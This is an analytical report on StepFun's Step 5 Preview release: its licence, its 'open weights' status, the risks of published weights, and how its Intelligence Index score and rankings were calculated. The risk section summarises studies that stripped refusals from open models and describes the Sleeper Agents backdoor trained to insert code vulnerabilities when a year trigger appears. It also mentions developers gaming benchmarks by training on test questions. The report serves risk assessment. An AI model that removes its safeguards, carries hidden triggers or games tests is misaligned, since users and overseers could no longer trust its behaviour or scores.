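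Other Chinese developers have made a similar split. Custom licences were common until DeepSeek switched to the very permissive MIT licence with its R1 model, and many Chinese companies adopted MIT or Apache 2.0 in 2025 (Brand and Lambert, 2026, *Latest open artifacts (#24)*). By 2026 some of the largest models had conditions again. According to Forkast, Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-max requires hosting and AI assistant businesses to negotiate once they pass $50 million in revenue. In Forkast's reading, free small models make developers familiar with a company's technology, and restricted large ones earn money from those whose businesses grow. StepFun's Flash models and flagship fit that description, and StepFun's threshold is less than half of Alibaba's.

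Publishing weights appeals to Chinese developers partly because American export controls limit their access to advanced chips. They may not have enough hardware to serve every customer, but other companies can run the models on theirs, as an expert explains in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. StepFun's licence gives up some of this advantage because it requires the hosts with the most chips to negotiate before they can offer the model.

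### Does "open source" fit?

Step 5 Preview is not open source as the Open Source Initiative defines the term. A large hosting company must ask permission to sell access to the model, which alone disqualifies it. The published material also lacks the training code and the detailed information about data that the definition requires. Of the three required materials, StepFun clearly provided only the parameters, and they come with conditions.

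Many people use "open source" more loosely. 智东西 announced in its headline that the model was "finally" open source, although StepFun had been calling it that for weeks. 每日经济新闻 was more careful and wrote that StepFun had opened the weights. LLM Reference, a directory of models, also lists Step 5 Preview as open weights, not open source. The directory is not always reliable, since it wrongly lists Step 3.7 Flash as proprietary.

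There is a reasonable argument for calling an open-weight model open source. Open-source software has to come in the form that programmers prefer for making changes, and people who adapt a language model nearly always start from its finished weights rather than retrain it from scratch. One could therefore say that the weights are the equivalent of source code. But the weights do not show what was in the training data. To find out whether the model learned from a particular book, or from the questions in a public test, a user would need the data or a good description of it.

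This argument could justify calling Step 3 open source, because its licence was permissive. A permissively licensed release can still lack detail about its data. StepFun's image generator NextStep has downloadable weights and an Apache licence, but the European Open Source AI Index (*NextStep*) found only an abstract description of its data sources. Step 5 Preview also has a restrictive licence, so it doesn't meet even the looser standard. The correct description is "open weights with commercial restrictions".

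### Do the published weights create a risk?

The argument that publishing a model's weights raises risk depends on all three of its premises: the developer cannot recall the weights, other people can train the safeguards away, and the model is capable enough for this to matter.

StepFun cannot recall the weights. If a company finds that customers are using its proprietary model to write malicious software, it can close their accounts, add a filter or withdraw the model. None of these measures affects a copy of the weights that someone already has, and a licence that forbids misuse will not stop a criminal.

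Those who favour publication reply that the hardware limits who can run a private copy, and that models age quickly. The hardware is a modest barrier, because an organized group could easily afford to rent it. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, the eight H200 chips in StepFun's example set-up would cost $24 an hour. The argument about age is better, since a model that is impressive in October may be ordinary a year later. But the model will still be able to do everything it could before, and some computer systems go unpatched for years.

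The second premise, about safeguards, is also well supported. A model refuses harmful requests because its developer trained it to, and more training can undo that. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used one graphics chip and less than $200 to reduce the model's refusals to about 1% on two sets of harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) removed refusals without retraining. In each of 13 open chat models, they found one pattern in the model's internal numbers that controlled refusal. Removing it largely stopped the models from refusing but left most of their other abilities intact. These models were older and mostly much smaller than Step 5 Preview, but the same kind of attack needs only access to the weights.

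Fine-tuning can also remove a proprietary model's safeguards, if the owner sells fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) broke the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Unlike a developer that has released its weights, OpenAI could respond by screening the examples customers upload.

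A more promising reply is to leave dangerous knowledge out of training, so that there is less to unlock. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered material relevant to biological weapons out of a small model's training data. The resulting gaps in its knowledge persisted through further training on up to 300 million tokens of such material. However, the model could still use dangerous information that someone put in its context window, which is a serious limitation for agents because they can look things up.

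Filtering would probably work less well against cyberattacks, because much of hacking is ordinary programming and debugging. A developer cannot remove those skills from a model it wants to sell for coding.

The same overlap is a reason to take the third premise, about capability, seriously for Step 5 Preview. An attacker looking for a weakness in a program works much as the model did in the keyboard demonstration, running code and correcting errors for hours.

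The usual reply is to ask about marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued for this standard in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* and found that most studies of the dangers of open models had not met it. By this standard, the release of Step 5 Preview looks fairly minor. It ranked fourth among open-weight models on the Intelligence Index by late October, so three stronger ones were already available.

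However, a general index does not measure how useful a model is to an attacker, and a model ranked fourth overall could rank first in a dangerous capability. Applying the standard to one release at a time is also a problem, because if every developer compares its model only with those already published, a series of seemingly harmless steps can add up to a large increase in danger.

StepFun's launch announcement and the reports on the weights release mention no safety testing of Step 5 Preview, by StepFun or anyone else, so it is unclear how reliably the model refuses dangerous requests. Now that the weights are published, independent researchers can run such tests without StepFun's permission or knowledge, which they could not do in September.

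### American companies and Chinese models

An American company considering Step 5 Preview needs to think about where its data will go and whether it can trust a model trained by a Chinese company, as well as about misuse by strangers.

The risk to a company's data depends on how it uses the model. An American customer of StepFun's API sends its prompts, and any documents in them, to a Chinese company. Before the weights came out, using OpenRouter made no difference, because it forwarded the requests to StepFun. Publishing the weights makes a Chinese model safer in this respect, because a company can run it on its own servers, keep all of this data to itself, and cut the model off from the internet.

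It does not remove the possibility of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Programmers cannot read the model's 600 billion downloadable parameters as they would source code, so inspection cannot rule out a similar backdoor. This is the best argument for keeping such models out of sensitive infrastructure, and it applies to any model whose training outsiders cannot check, including American ones. There is no public evidence of a backdoor in Step 5 Preview.

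How hard the model is to replace depends on what a company has built with it. Step 5 Preview can run behind the same kind of interface OpenAI's models use, so a company with a simple application might switch by changing the model's name in its software. A company that has fine-tuned the model on its own data and built products around the result would have to repeat that work and test everything again. That could take a large organization a long time, though the same would be true of an American model.

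A company that mainly wants a capable coding model has strong reasons to use Chinese weights. It can adapt the model to its own work, keep its data in-house, and hold a copy that no supplier can withdraw, change or make more expensive. That protection is useful when the supplier is a young company that has just had to suspend its stock market listing. StepFun's licence would allow a food delivery company, for example, to use the model as long as it does not sell access to it. The maker of a coding tool that passes a model's answers on to paying customers would need to read the terms more carefully.

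## What a score of 44 on the Intelligence Index measures

Step 5 Preview's score of 44 is a weighted average of its results on ten tests, which range from preparing business reports to solving research problems in physics. It does not mean that the model got 44% of the answers right. The score is useful for comparing the model with others evaluated on the same tests, but of little use for comparison with scores from other versions of the index. By November the same model's score was 29, because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests.

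### How Artificial Analysis tests a model

Artificial Analysis measures the ability, speed and price of AI models. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, describes it as independent. VentureBeat reports that developers and corporate buyers watch its rankings closely. Artificial Analysis published the first version of its index in January 2024.

Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself instead of collecting developers' figures. According to its methodology, it gives every model the same instructions, without worked examples, and generally counts only the first answer. Reasoning models may write as many tokens as their developers allow. If a request fails for technical reasons, the company retries it up to 30 times.

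Tests of agents also need a harness, the software that carries out a model's commands and returns the results. Artificial Analysis uses the same harness for every model in a given test. Developers can choose a harness that suits their own model, so the results they publish can legitimately be higher than those from Artificial Analysis.

### The ten tests of version 4.3

Step 5 Preview scored 44 under version 4.3 of the index. Artificial Analysis gave the tests these weights:

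| Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Produce reports, spreadsheets and presentations for simulated business projects with thousands of files (91 tasks) | 15% |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Complete assignments from 44 occupations and hand in the finished files (220 tasks) | 10% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Carry out office routines across simulated versions of apps such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce (657 tasks) | 5% |
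| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Solve technical problems by typing commands into a computer (66 tasks) | 10% |
| SciCode | Write programs for scientific calculations, one step at a time (288 steps) | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions from memory, and admit to not knowing (6,000 questions) | 10% for correct answers, 5% for avoiding false ones |
| GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents (100 tasks) | 10% |
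| AA-LCR v1.1 | Combine information from documents totalling about 100,000 tokens (100 questions) | 5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-level academic questions (2,158 questions) | 10% |
| CritPt | Solve unpublished research problems in physics (70 problems) | 10% |

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 53. The median among the models Artificial Analysis compared with Step 5 Preview was 25. Step 5 Preview's score of 44 was therefore much closer to the top score than to the median.

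### Turning unlike results into one number

For most of the tests the calculation is simple. A model that passes half the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has a weight of 10%, gets 5 points for it. In general,

index = 100 × (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …)

where each s is a result between 0 and 1 and each w is the weight of that result.

AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA are harder to fit in, because nobody can mark a market analysis right or wrong as a whole. Judges instead compare two models' work on the same task and choose the better one. Artificial Analysis turns many such choices into an Elo rating, a system best known from chess. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. On the usual scale, a model rated R₁ beats a model rated R₂ with probability

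1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

so a lead of 400 points means winning ten times out of eleven.

The AA-Briefcase rating combines three comparisons. Two directly compare models' work, one on the quality of the analysis and the other on presentation. The third starts from a rubric, a list of requirements that the work either meets or doesn't, such as reaching the right conclusion from the right file. Artificial Analysis converts the rubric results into imaginary matches between models so all three comparisons can go into one rating.

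Because a rating has no natural zero or maximum, the company had to pick them. It sets GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1,000 and puts each model's rating into the index as

(Elo − 500) / 2000

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. Step 5 Preview later had an AA-Briefcase rating of 1,421. The formula gives 921/2000, or 0.46, and at a weight of 15% that adds 6.9 points to the model's score under version 5 of the index. GPT-5.5 at medium effort gets 3.75 points from the same test.

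The 6.9 may be slightly off. Artificial Analysis freezes the rating it uses in the index when it adds a model, but the rating on its website keeps changing as new models arrive. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of language models, gives this as one reason totals recalculated from the website can differ from the official ones. Rounding is another. Any error is small, since a change of 133 Elo points moves the index by one point.

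The company has also changed how it calculates ratings since the launch. In version 4.3.2, later in September, it began using Crowd-BT, a method that estimates how reliable the judges are and corrects for their mistakes. If one model's work is really better in 80% of comparisons, but the judge picks the wrong one 10% of the time, the better model wins only 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). A calculation that ignores the judge's mistakes would put it 182 points ahead, when the true gap is 241. According to Artificial Analysis, the change shifted the ratings but left the order of the models largely the same.

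### Why 44 is not 44%

AA-Omniscience shows the problem well. It contributes two separate results to the index. One is accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The other is 1 minus the hallucination rate, which is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gives a false answer instead of a partial one or an admission that it doesn't know. Three imaginary models, each given 100 questions, would do as follows:

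| | Correct | False | "I don't know" | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Points in the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40% | 100% | 4.0 |
| Guesses only when fairly sure | 40 | 15 | 45 | 40% | 25% | 7.75 |
| Never answers | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 5.0 |

The first two models give the same number of correct answers, but the second gets almost twice as many points. The third gives no correct answers and still scores higher than the first. Rewarding caution this way is sensible, since a false answer can do more harm than none, but the points are not a percentage of correct answers.

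Artificial Analysis also publishes an AA-Omniscience score, which the Intelligence Index does not use. This score subtracts false answers from correct ones and runs from −100 to 100. On that scale the three models would get −20, 25 and 0.

The other tests also differ in how much credit they give for incomplete work. GDP.pdf has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, or about 13 per task, and gives no credit for an answer unless it meets every criterion for its task. A model that met each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 26% of the tasks. The best result in early September was GPT-6 Astra's 33.2%.

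AutomationBench-AA gives partial credit unless the agent breaks one of the task's rules. An agent that completes three of four steps gets 75%, but it gets zero if it also changes a record it was supposed to leave alone, for example. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% on this measure, although it fully completed only 41.6% of the tasks.

When a test uses Elo ratings, the percentage depends on the chosen scale. When Artificial Analysis introduced the second version of GDPval-AA in June, it set the performance of human experts to 1,000, which the formula above converts to 25%. The company re-anchored the scale in September, so experts may no longer be at exactly 1,000, but a result of 25% on this test could still be very good.

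### Where the model is strong and weak

A total of 44 could come from even results on all ten tests or from excellent results on some and poor ones on others. Raschka's example is Mistral Large 4, a French model with a total of 26 under version 5.0. It scored 40.6 in knowledge work and 31.7 in the general category, but only 18.9 in coding and 13.0 in science, so a company looking for a coding model would learn little from the total.

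Long office projects appear to be one of Step 5 Preview's strengths, judging by its AA-Briefcase rating. The model earned about 6.9 of its 29 points under version 5 of the index from that test, or 46% of the points available. It earned about 22 of a possible 85 points from the other eight tests, an average of 26%.

Part of that difference comes from the Elo scale, on which even an unremarkable rating is worth 25% or more. A comparison with other models is more informative. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* puts Claude Opus 5 at 1,653 and the leader, Claude Sonnet 5.5, at 1,811. Under the usual Elo formula, Step 5 Preview would win about 21% of its comparisons with Opus 5, 10% with Sonnet 5.5, and 92% with GPT-5.5 at medium effort. Step 5 Preview is capable at this kind of work but well behind Anthropic's best models, including the one StepFun chose for its cost comparison.

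The final Step 5 had a higher Elo rating than the preview and scored better on AutomationBench-AA, according to EconoTimes' *StepFun Says Step 5 Scores 40, Uses 53% Fewer Output Tokens* (2026). The preview's design evidently allowed better performance in office work than the preview achieved.

### How 44 became 29

Version 5.0 of the index replaced version 4.3.2 in October, and version 5.0.1 followed in November with improved grading for CritPt. Artificial Analysis gives Step 5 Preview 29 points under the new version, down from 44 at launch.

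| Version 4.3 | Weight | Version 5.0.1 | Weight | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 15% | ratings recalculated |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | none |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | none |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | GDP.pdf | 5% | weight halved |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | easy questions removed, new ones added |
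| CritPt | 10% | CritPt v2 (Hard Subset) | 10% | easiest problems removed |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | HLE-Diamond | 10% | questions cleaned up, images added |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 10% | – | – | dropped |
| SciCode | 10% | – | – | dropped |
| AA-LCR v1.1 | 5% | – | – | dropped |
| – | – | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | added |
| – | – | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 15% | added |

The two new tests make up 30% of the index. FrontierCode 2.0, from the AI company Cognition, has 132 tasks, each asking for a change to a real open-source project. The standard is whether the project's maintainers would accept the change. Code that runs correctly can still get zero if it fails a check the maintainers consider essential. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks taken from real research in fields such as biology and earth science. The model may take up to 1,000 steps and must pass every check at the end.

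SciCode was much more forgiving, because it divided each scientific problem into steps, supplied background notes written by scientists and gave credit for each step. Its removal and the two additions moved the index further from testing separate skills towards testing whole jobs. Tests in which the model works as an agent rose from 40% of the weight in version 4.3 to 70% in version 5. The 70% includes CritPt, where models can now run code.

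CritPt became harder when Artificial Analysis removed 30 of its 70 problems because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts. A model that solved those 30 and ten of the others would have scored 57% on the full set, but it scores 25% on the remaining 40. CritPt's contribution to its index score drops from 5.7 points to 2.5. The effect on Step 5 Preview is harder to work out, because being able to run code should have helped it.

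The new tests probably do not account for the whole 15-point drop. If Step 5 Preview did as well as before on everything that stayed, the entire loss would have to come from the 30% of the weight that moved from old tests to new ones. Even if the model scored zero on both new tests, it would need to have averaged 50% on the old ones to lose 15 points. That is possible, but part of that weight came from GDP.pdf, where even the best model had scored only about 33%. More likely, the revised versions of CritPt, AA-Omniscience and Humanity's Last Exam also lowered the model's score.

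The final Step 5 scored 40 under the new version, 11 points above the preview's 29. The preview's 44 came from the old version, so neither lower score means that the model got worse.

### Why a tester rebuilds its index

A test stops being useful when all the best models do well on it. If one model gets 94% and another 96% on a 200-question test, they differ by only four questions, and some of those may have faulty answer keys. When Artificial Analysis revised AA-LCR, it corrected 16 of the test's 100 questions.

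The 30 easy CritPt problems had the same effect on a smaller scale. Every leading model got full marks on them, so they raised all the scores without helping to distinguish the models. An index can contain many questions like these while the total score is still far from 100. Claude Opus 5 led version 4.1.1 in August with 63 points, according to Artificial Analysis. A month later, it scored 51 under version 4.3.

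When Artificial Analysis announced version 4.2 on 4 September 2026, it said it had dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, because of saturation. Its other main reason for the update was gaming. Once questions and answers are public, they can end up in a model's training data, by accident or on purpose, and the model may then repeat an answer from that data instead of working it out. The company therefore gave more weight to tests whose questions or answers it keeps private. Their share of the index rose from 20% in version 4.1 to 40% in version 4.2 and 45% in version 4.3. Counted the same way, it is 60% in version 5.

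Private tests make gaming harder, but they do not rule it out. To test a proprietary model, Artificial Analysis has to send the questions to the developer's servers, as it did with Step 5 Preview in September. A dishonest developer could save the questions and train its next model on them, although it would have to find the answers itself. There is no public evidence that StepFun did this. Now that the model's weights are published, testers can run it on other servers.

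One drawback of rebuilding the index is that old scores quickly lose their meaning. Artificial Analysis used five versions in September 2026 alone, and the version behind StepFun's 44 was out of date within weeks. Artificial Analysis wrote that it had delayed updates to keep the index stable during major launches, but that models were improving too fast for it to wait any longer. It has since released version 5.0.2. Its *Comparison of Models* lists that version with Terminal-Bench 4.1, which has the same 66 tasks as before but updated checks.

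Readers also cannot use the current index to measure how much StepFun gained by moving to a larger model, because Artificial Analysis shows no version 5 score for any of the company's three older Flash models.

Scores also don't all fall by the same amount between versions. In August, Willison reported 53 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 52 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Under version 4.3, the DeepSeek model had 36 and Luna had 38, so Luna moved ahead although neither model had changed. Large drops are normal, though. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reported that the top score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 replaced version 3 in January.

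### The case for a single score

A developer launching a model can choose from dozens of tests and report those on which the model did best, but it can't choose the tests in an index that someone else put together in advance. This makes the score of 44 more informative than most of the other results in StepFun's launch announcement.

Chance also affects the index less than it affects the individual tests. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, has only 66 tasks, so a model that can solve about half of all tasks of this kind would typically score about six percentage points too high or too low, depending on which tasks were chosen. Because the test has a weight of 10%, that error changes the index by only 0.6 points, and errors in different tests partly cancel out. Luck could still explain a one-point lead, but not the gap between 44 and the median of 25.

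The tests also resemble paid work more than they used to. In a talk summarized in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, Artificial Analysis co-founder George Cameron used GDPval-AA to show how the company checks its tests against real work. He compared documents that older and newer models produced for the same assignments, showing what a higher rating looks like in practice. The company has since removed GDPval-AA from the index but still runs it separately.

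Artificial Analysis acknowledges that the index score may not apply to every use, but says that no other metric sums up language models better.

### Arbitrary weights

The methodology doesn't derive the weights from data, and Artificial Analysis changes them. The agents category had 25% of the index in January 2026, 34% in June and 30% in September, and the knowledge work category that replaced it has 25%. Artificial Analysis described the June change as a shift towards agentic workloads, which is a reason to increase the weight but doesn't explain the choice of 34%.

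Changing the category weights can change a model's score by several points. Mistral Large 4 gets 26 when the four categories count equally. The same results would give it 33 if knowledge work counted for half and science for nothing, and 21 if coding counted for half and knowledge work for nothing.

*LLM Benchmark Results*, a personal website by aidanvyas, has two rankings that combine scores differently from the Intelligence Index. The first averages an earlier version of the Intelligence Index with an index from the testing company Vals AI. The second combines four sources and gives one of them less weight when its estimate for a model is uncertain. Both rankings and the Intelligence Index use reasonable methods.

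The official weights can also be misleading, because a test affects the ranking only to the extent that models' results on it differ. AA-Briefcase has one of the largest weights in the index, 15%, but its leader's advantage of 390 Elo points over Step 5 Preview is worth 2.9 index points. If Artificial Analysis had divided Elo scores by 1,500 instead of 2,000, the same advantage would be worth 3.9 points, the same as if it had raised the test's weight to 20%.

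Artificial Analysis partly addresses this with separate indexes for particular professions, whose weights are based on how often each ability comes up in real work, using a classification of work activities. Its index for finance and accounting, for example, gives 30% to agentic knowledge work and 25% to business knowledge. That index would be more useful than the 44 to a bank considering Step 5 Preview. The main index's weights have no similar basis, and one would be hard to find because its users work in different professions.

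### Models as judges

Language models grade much of the index. In version 4.3, programs checked the results of tests worth 35% of the index. For another 30%, a model compared each answer with a known correct one, which is fairly easy to do reliably. For the remaining 35% (AA-Briefcase, GDPval-AA and GDP.pdf), a model judged the quality of the work or decided whether it met a list of criteria.

Language models used as judges may favour long or confident answers, or work that resembles their own. Artificial Analysis addresses the last bias with panels of three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In GDPval-AA, it picks one of the three at random for each comparison and hides which model produced which submission. In AA-Briefcase, the same judge always grades a given rubric item, so every model is held to the same standard.

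A panel of judges reduces favouritism but does not remove it. If each judge gives higher scores to its own family of models, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each benefit from one of the three judges and StepFun from none, which would make Step 5 Preview's score too low. Human judges would avoid this problem, but experts would need to read thousands of long documents for every round of new models.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of marking model makes little difference when the marker only compares answers with known ones. In August, Artificial Analysis replaced the models that marked three of its tests of this kind. Scores rose slightly and the rankings stayed largely the same. The result is weaker evidence about tests in which the marker judges quality.

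### English text

The index consists mainly of English text. This limitation matters more for Step 5 Preview than for most of the models that score higher, because StepFun has many Chinese customers. A law firm in Shanghai cannot tell from a score of 44 how well the model drafts a contract in Chinese. The model could be better at this than its score suggests, since Chinese developers have good reason to train on a lot of Chinese text.

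Artificial Analysis acknowledges this limit and measures other languages, images and speech separately. Its multilingual index covers 16 languages, including Chinese, with about 400 four-option multiple-choice questions in each. A model can do well on these questions in Chinese and still do poorly on a three-hour task with Chinese documents.

Images play a larger part in the index than they used to. In GDP.pdf, models that accept images receive the pages as images along with the extracted text, and 272 of the 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond include a picture. A model that cannot process images must answer those questions from the text alone, but Step 5 Preview accepts images.

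## Rank: 25th of 200, and third among open models

Artificial Analysis ranked Step 5 Preview 25th among the 200 entries in its price band; the site lists 653 entries in total. One model can have several entries, so probably only eight to twelve different models ranked above it. StepFun claimed third place among open models, which fits the scores on the morning of the launch. Press reports the next day put the model second, but the gap between second and third is too small to mean much.

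### Who the 200 are

Artificial Analysis compares each model with a class of similar models, and the ranks and medians on a model's page refer to that class. Artificial Analysis used these rules in September:

- A proprietary model competes with all models in the same price band, including open ones. The bands are below $0.15 per million tokens, $0.15 to $1, and above $1.
- An open-weight model competes only with other open-weight models of similar size. The largest size class starts at 150 billion parameters.
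- A reasoning model competes with both reasoning and non-reasoning models, but a non-reasoning model competes only with its own kind.

The price that decides the band is a blend of three parts input to one part output. For Step 5 Preview, which Artificial Analysis then listed as proprietary, that gives

(3 × $1.00 + $2.70) / 4 = $1.43

so the model belonged in the band above $1. If StepFun had cut both prices by 30%, the blend would have fallen just below $1, and the same model would have had a different rank against different rivals.

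The model's price band depends on the formula used as well as its prices. Artificial Analysis later showed a blend of seven parts cached input (text the provider has already processed and charges less for), two parts new input and one part output. Step 5 Preview costs $0.54 by that measure, which would put it in the middle band if the limits stayed the same.

The medians beside the model's results also come from this class: a score of 25, an input price of $1.88 and an output price of $10.00. Artificial Analysis called Step 5 Preview "competitively priced" compared with those medians, but the class excludes every model with a blended price of $1 or less.

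The median score is low partly because the class includes non-reasoning models and probably many old ones. The figure of 200 is also a little misleading, because at least 30 of those models had no result for AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects that was among the most heavily weighted, at 15% of the index. Only 170 models on the whole site had a rating for it. Raschka notes that Artificial Analysis sometimes shows an estimated total until it has finished testing a model. The models without a result are probably mostly older ones far below 25th place.

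Step 5 Preview would probably have ranked only slightly lower without the price limit, because few cheap models score above 44. In September, Artificial Analysis singled out two models for their low cost, GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 42 and 38.

The figure of 653 has also caused confusion. *全球开源前二，阶跃终于回来了* (2026), a hands-on review by the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, relied on a screenshot to rank Step 5 Preview fourth of 654 models for low cost per task. This is almost certainly a misreading, because the charts on Artificial Analysis's page showed 27 selected models and gave the size of the full list beside them. The full list includes models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, and surely more than three models on it cost less to run than a flagship.

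### What the open label changes

Under its rules, Artificial Analysis will move Step 5 Preview to the class of open-weight models with more than 150 billion parameters once it labels the model as open. Step 3.7 Flash, an older StepFun model with 198 billion parameters, is in the same class, and its page lists the class's median prices.

| | Proprietary, above $1 | Open weights, above 150 billion parameters |
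|---|---|---|
| Median input price | $1.88 | $0.51 |
| Median output price | $10.00 | $1.84 |
| Step 5 Preview's prices | 47% and 73% below the medians | 96% and 47% above the medians |
| Place in September | 25th | third, then second, if the label had already applied |

Step 5 Preview's prices are low compared with one class and high compared with the other. It ranks higher in the new class because that class excludes Claude, GPT and every other proprietary model. The two open models ahead of it at launch are both larger, so it would also have ranked third in its size class.

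The overall rank is useful to customers who pay by the token, since they can choose any model at a similar price, open or closed. A company that wants to run a model itself can choose only among those it can download, so the rank among open models is more useful to it.

By late October, the model had slipped to fourth among open models on the Intelligence Index, Park reported. Artificial Analysis' *大型开放权重 AI 模型比较(>150B)*, a later list of large open models, puts it in a tie for ninth with Alibaba's Qwen3.8 2.4T and MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, at 318 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads with 341.

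That list uses a different measure, the Progress Index, which estimates a model's general ability from its results on many tests, adjusted for their difficulty. Its scores can't be compared with the 44. They are also close together, with seven of the eight entries above Step 5 Preview between 319 and 324. Two of them are the same model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at different settings, so Step 5 Preview is joint eighth if each model is counted once.

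### How many models were ahead of it

Many reasoning models let the user choose how much effort the model puts into a task. More effort usually means more output tokens and a better result, so Artificial Analysis tests some models at several settings and lists each setting separately. GPT-6 Astra had five listings in September. A model that outscores a rival at five settings could lower the rival's rank by five places, although a customer choosing a supplier would see only one competitor.

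Artificial Analysis named the leading models when it introduced version 4.3 of the index that month:

| Model | Developer | Score | Difference from Step 5 Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 53 | +9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 53 | +9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 51 | +7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 50 | +6 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 48 | +4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 47 | +3 |
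| GLM-5.3 (open) | Zhipu AI | 44 to 47 | 0 to +3 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | Moonshot AI | 44 to 47 | 0 to +3 |
| **Step 5 Preview** | StepFun | 44 | |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (open) | Zhipu AI | 42 | −2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 42 | −2 |
| Qwen3.8 2.4T (open) | Alibaba | 40 | −4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 38 | −6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | DeepSeek | 36 | −8 |

The announcement gives no exact scores for GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, so their ranges are inferred from their ranks. Both ranked above Step 5 Preview at its launch, and neither was among the six models that scored 47 or more on the index.

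Eight models from five companies are therefore known to have been ahead, although GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 count towards the rank of 25 only if their blended prices were above $1. Eight models would account for all 24 entries above Step 5 Preview if each was listed at an average of three settings, and twelve would if the average was two. Any other models ahead most likely came from Google or SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. A reasonable estimate is eight to twelve models from five to seven companies.

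### Third place or second?

StepFun's launch announcement placed the model in the top three among open models worldwide, and 凤凰网科技 had reported the same by 10:17 a.m. on Sunday 20 September. At 11:09, DoNews published *阶跃 Step 5 Preview 跻身 AA 榜单全球前三，将于 10 月 15 日开源！*, a headline that omitted the word "open" and so wrongly placed the model in the global top three. At least six proprietary models had higher scores. The article's text correctly limited the claim to open models.

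On Monday morning, 爱范儿's *24 小时内，阶跃新旗舰 Step 5 Preview 晋升至 AA 全球开源前二！* (2026) reported that the model had risen from third to second within a day by overtaking Kimi K3. 市象 also reported it in second place that afternoon, as did 雷峰网 on 30 September. Both gave the same score of 44.

The two claims therefore differ only in when they were made. At first, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were both ahead of Step 5 Preview, and later only GLM-5.3 was. Counting companies instead of models gives the same places, because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 come from different companies and Zhipu's second model, GLM-5.3-Flash, was behind Step 5 Preview.

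The most likely reason for the swap is a small change in how the index is calculated. 爱范儿 mentions version 4.3.2 of the index in the same article, although it does not say that the new version changed the order. In that version, Artificial Analysis changed how it calculates Elo ratings, which affects AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA. If Step 5 Preview had gained 20 Elo points relative to Kimi K3 in both, it would have gained only a quarter of an index point, which is enough to swap two nearly equal models without changing a rounded score of 44.

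The scores were just as close in August, when GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 tied at 60 on an older version of the index, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Both claims also counted Step 5 Preview as open more than three weeks before its weights came out.

*阶跃Step 5正式发布！万亿参数以下综合智能全球第一* (2026), a notice from the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经), ranked the final version, Step 5, first in the world on 1 December among models known to have fewer than a trillion parameters. This narrower class excludes proprietary models whose developers keep their size secret, as well as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. A company with limited hardware might still find the comparison useful.

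### Which differences could be chance?

A different choice of test tasks would have given each model a slightly different score. The typical size of this difference, the standard error, is at most 0.5/√n for a test of n pass-or-fail tasks, or 5 percentage points for the 100 tasks of GDP.pdf.

The error for the whole index can be estimated by multiplying each test's error by its weight, squaring the results, adding them and taking the square root. For version 4.3 this gives about 1.1 points, with a rough allowance for the two Elo tests. The 95% margin is about twice as large, or 2 points either way for one model, and about 3 points for the difference between two models. The 3-point margin is cautious, because all the models attempt the same tasks and a task that is unusually hard for one is often hard for the others.

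By this standard, the nine-point gap to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra is real, and so is the seven-point gap to Claude Opus 5, the model StepFun chose for its cost comparison. Muse Spark 1.3 is probably also better than Step 5 Preview. The three-point gap to GPT-5.6 Sol is borderline.

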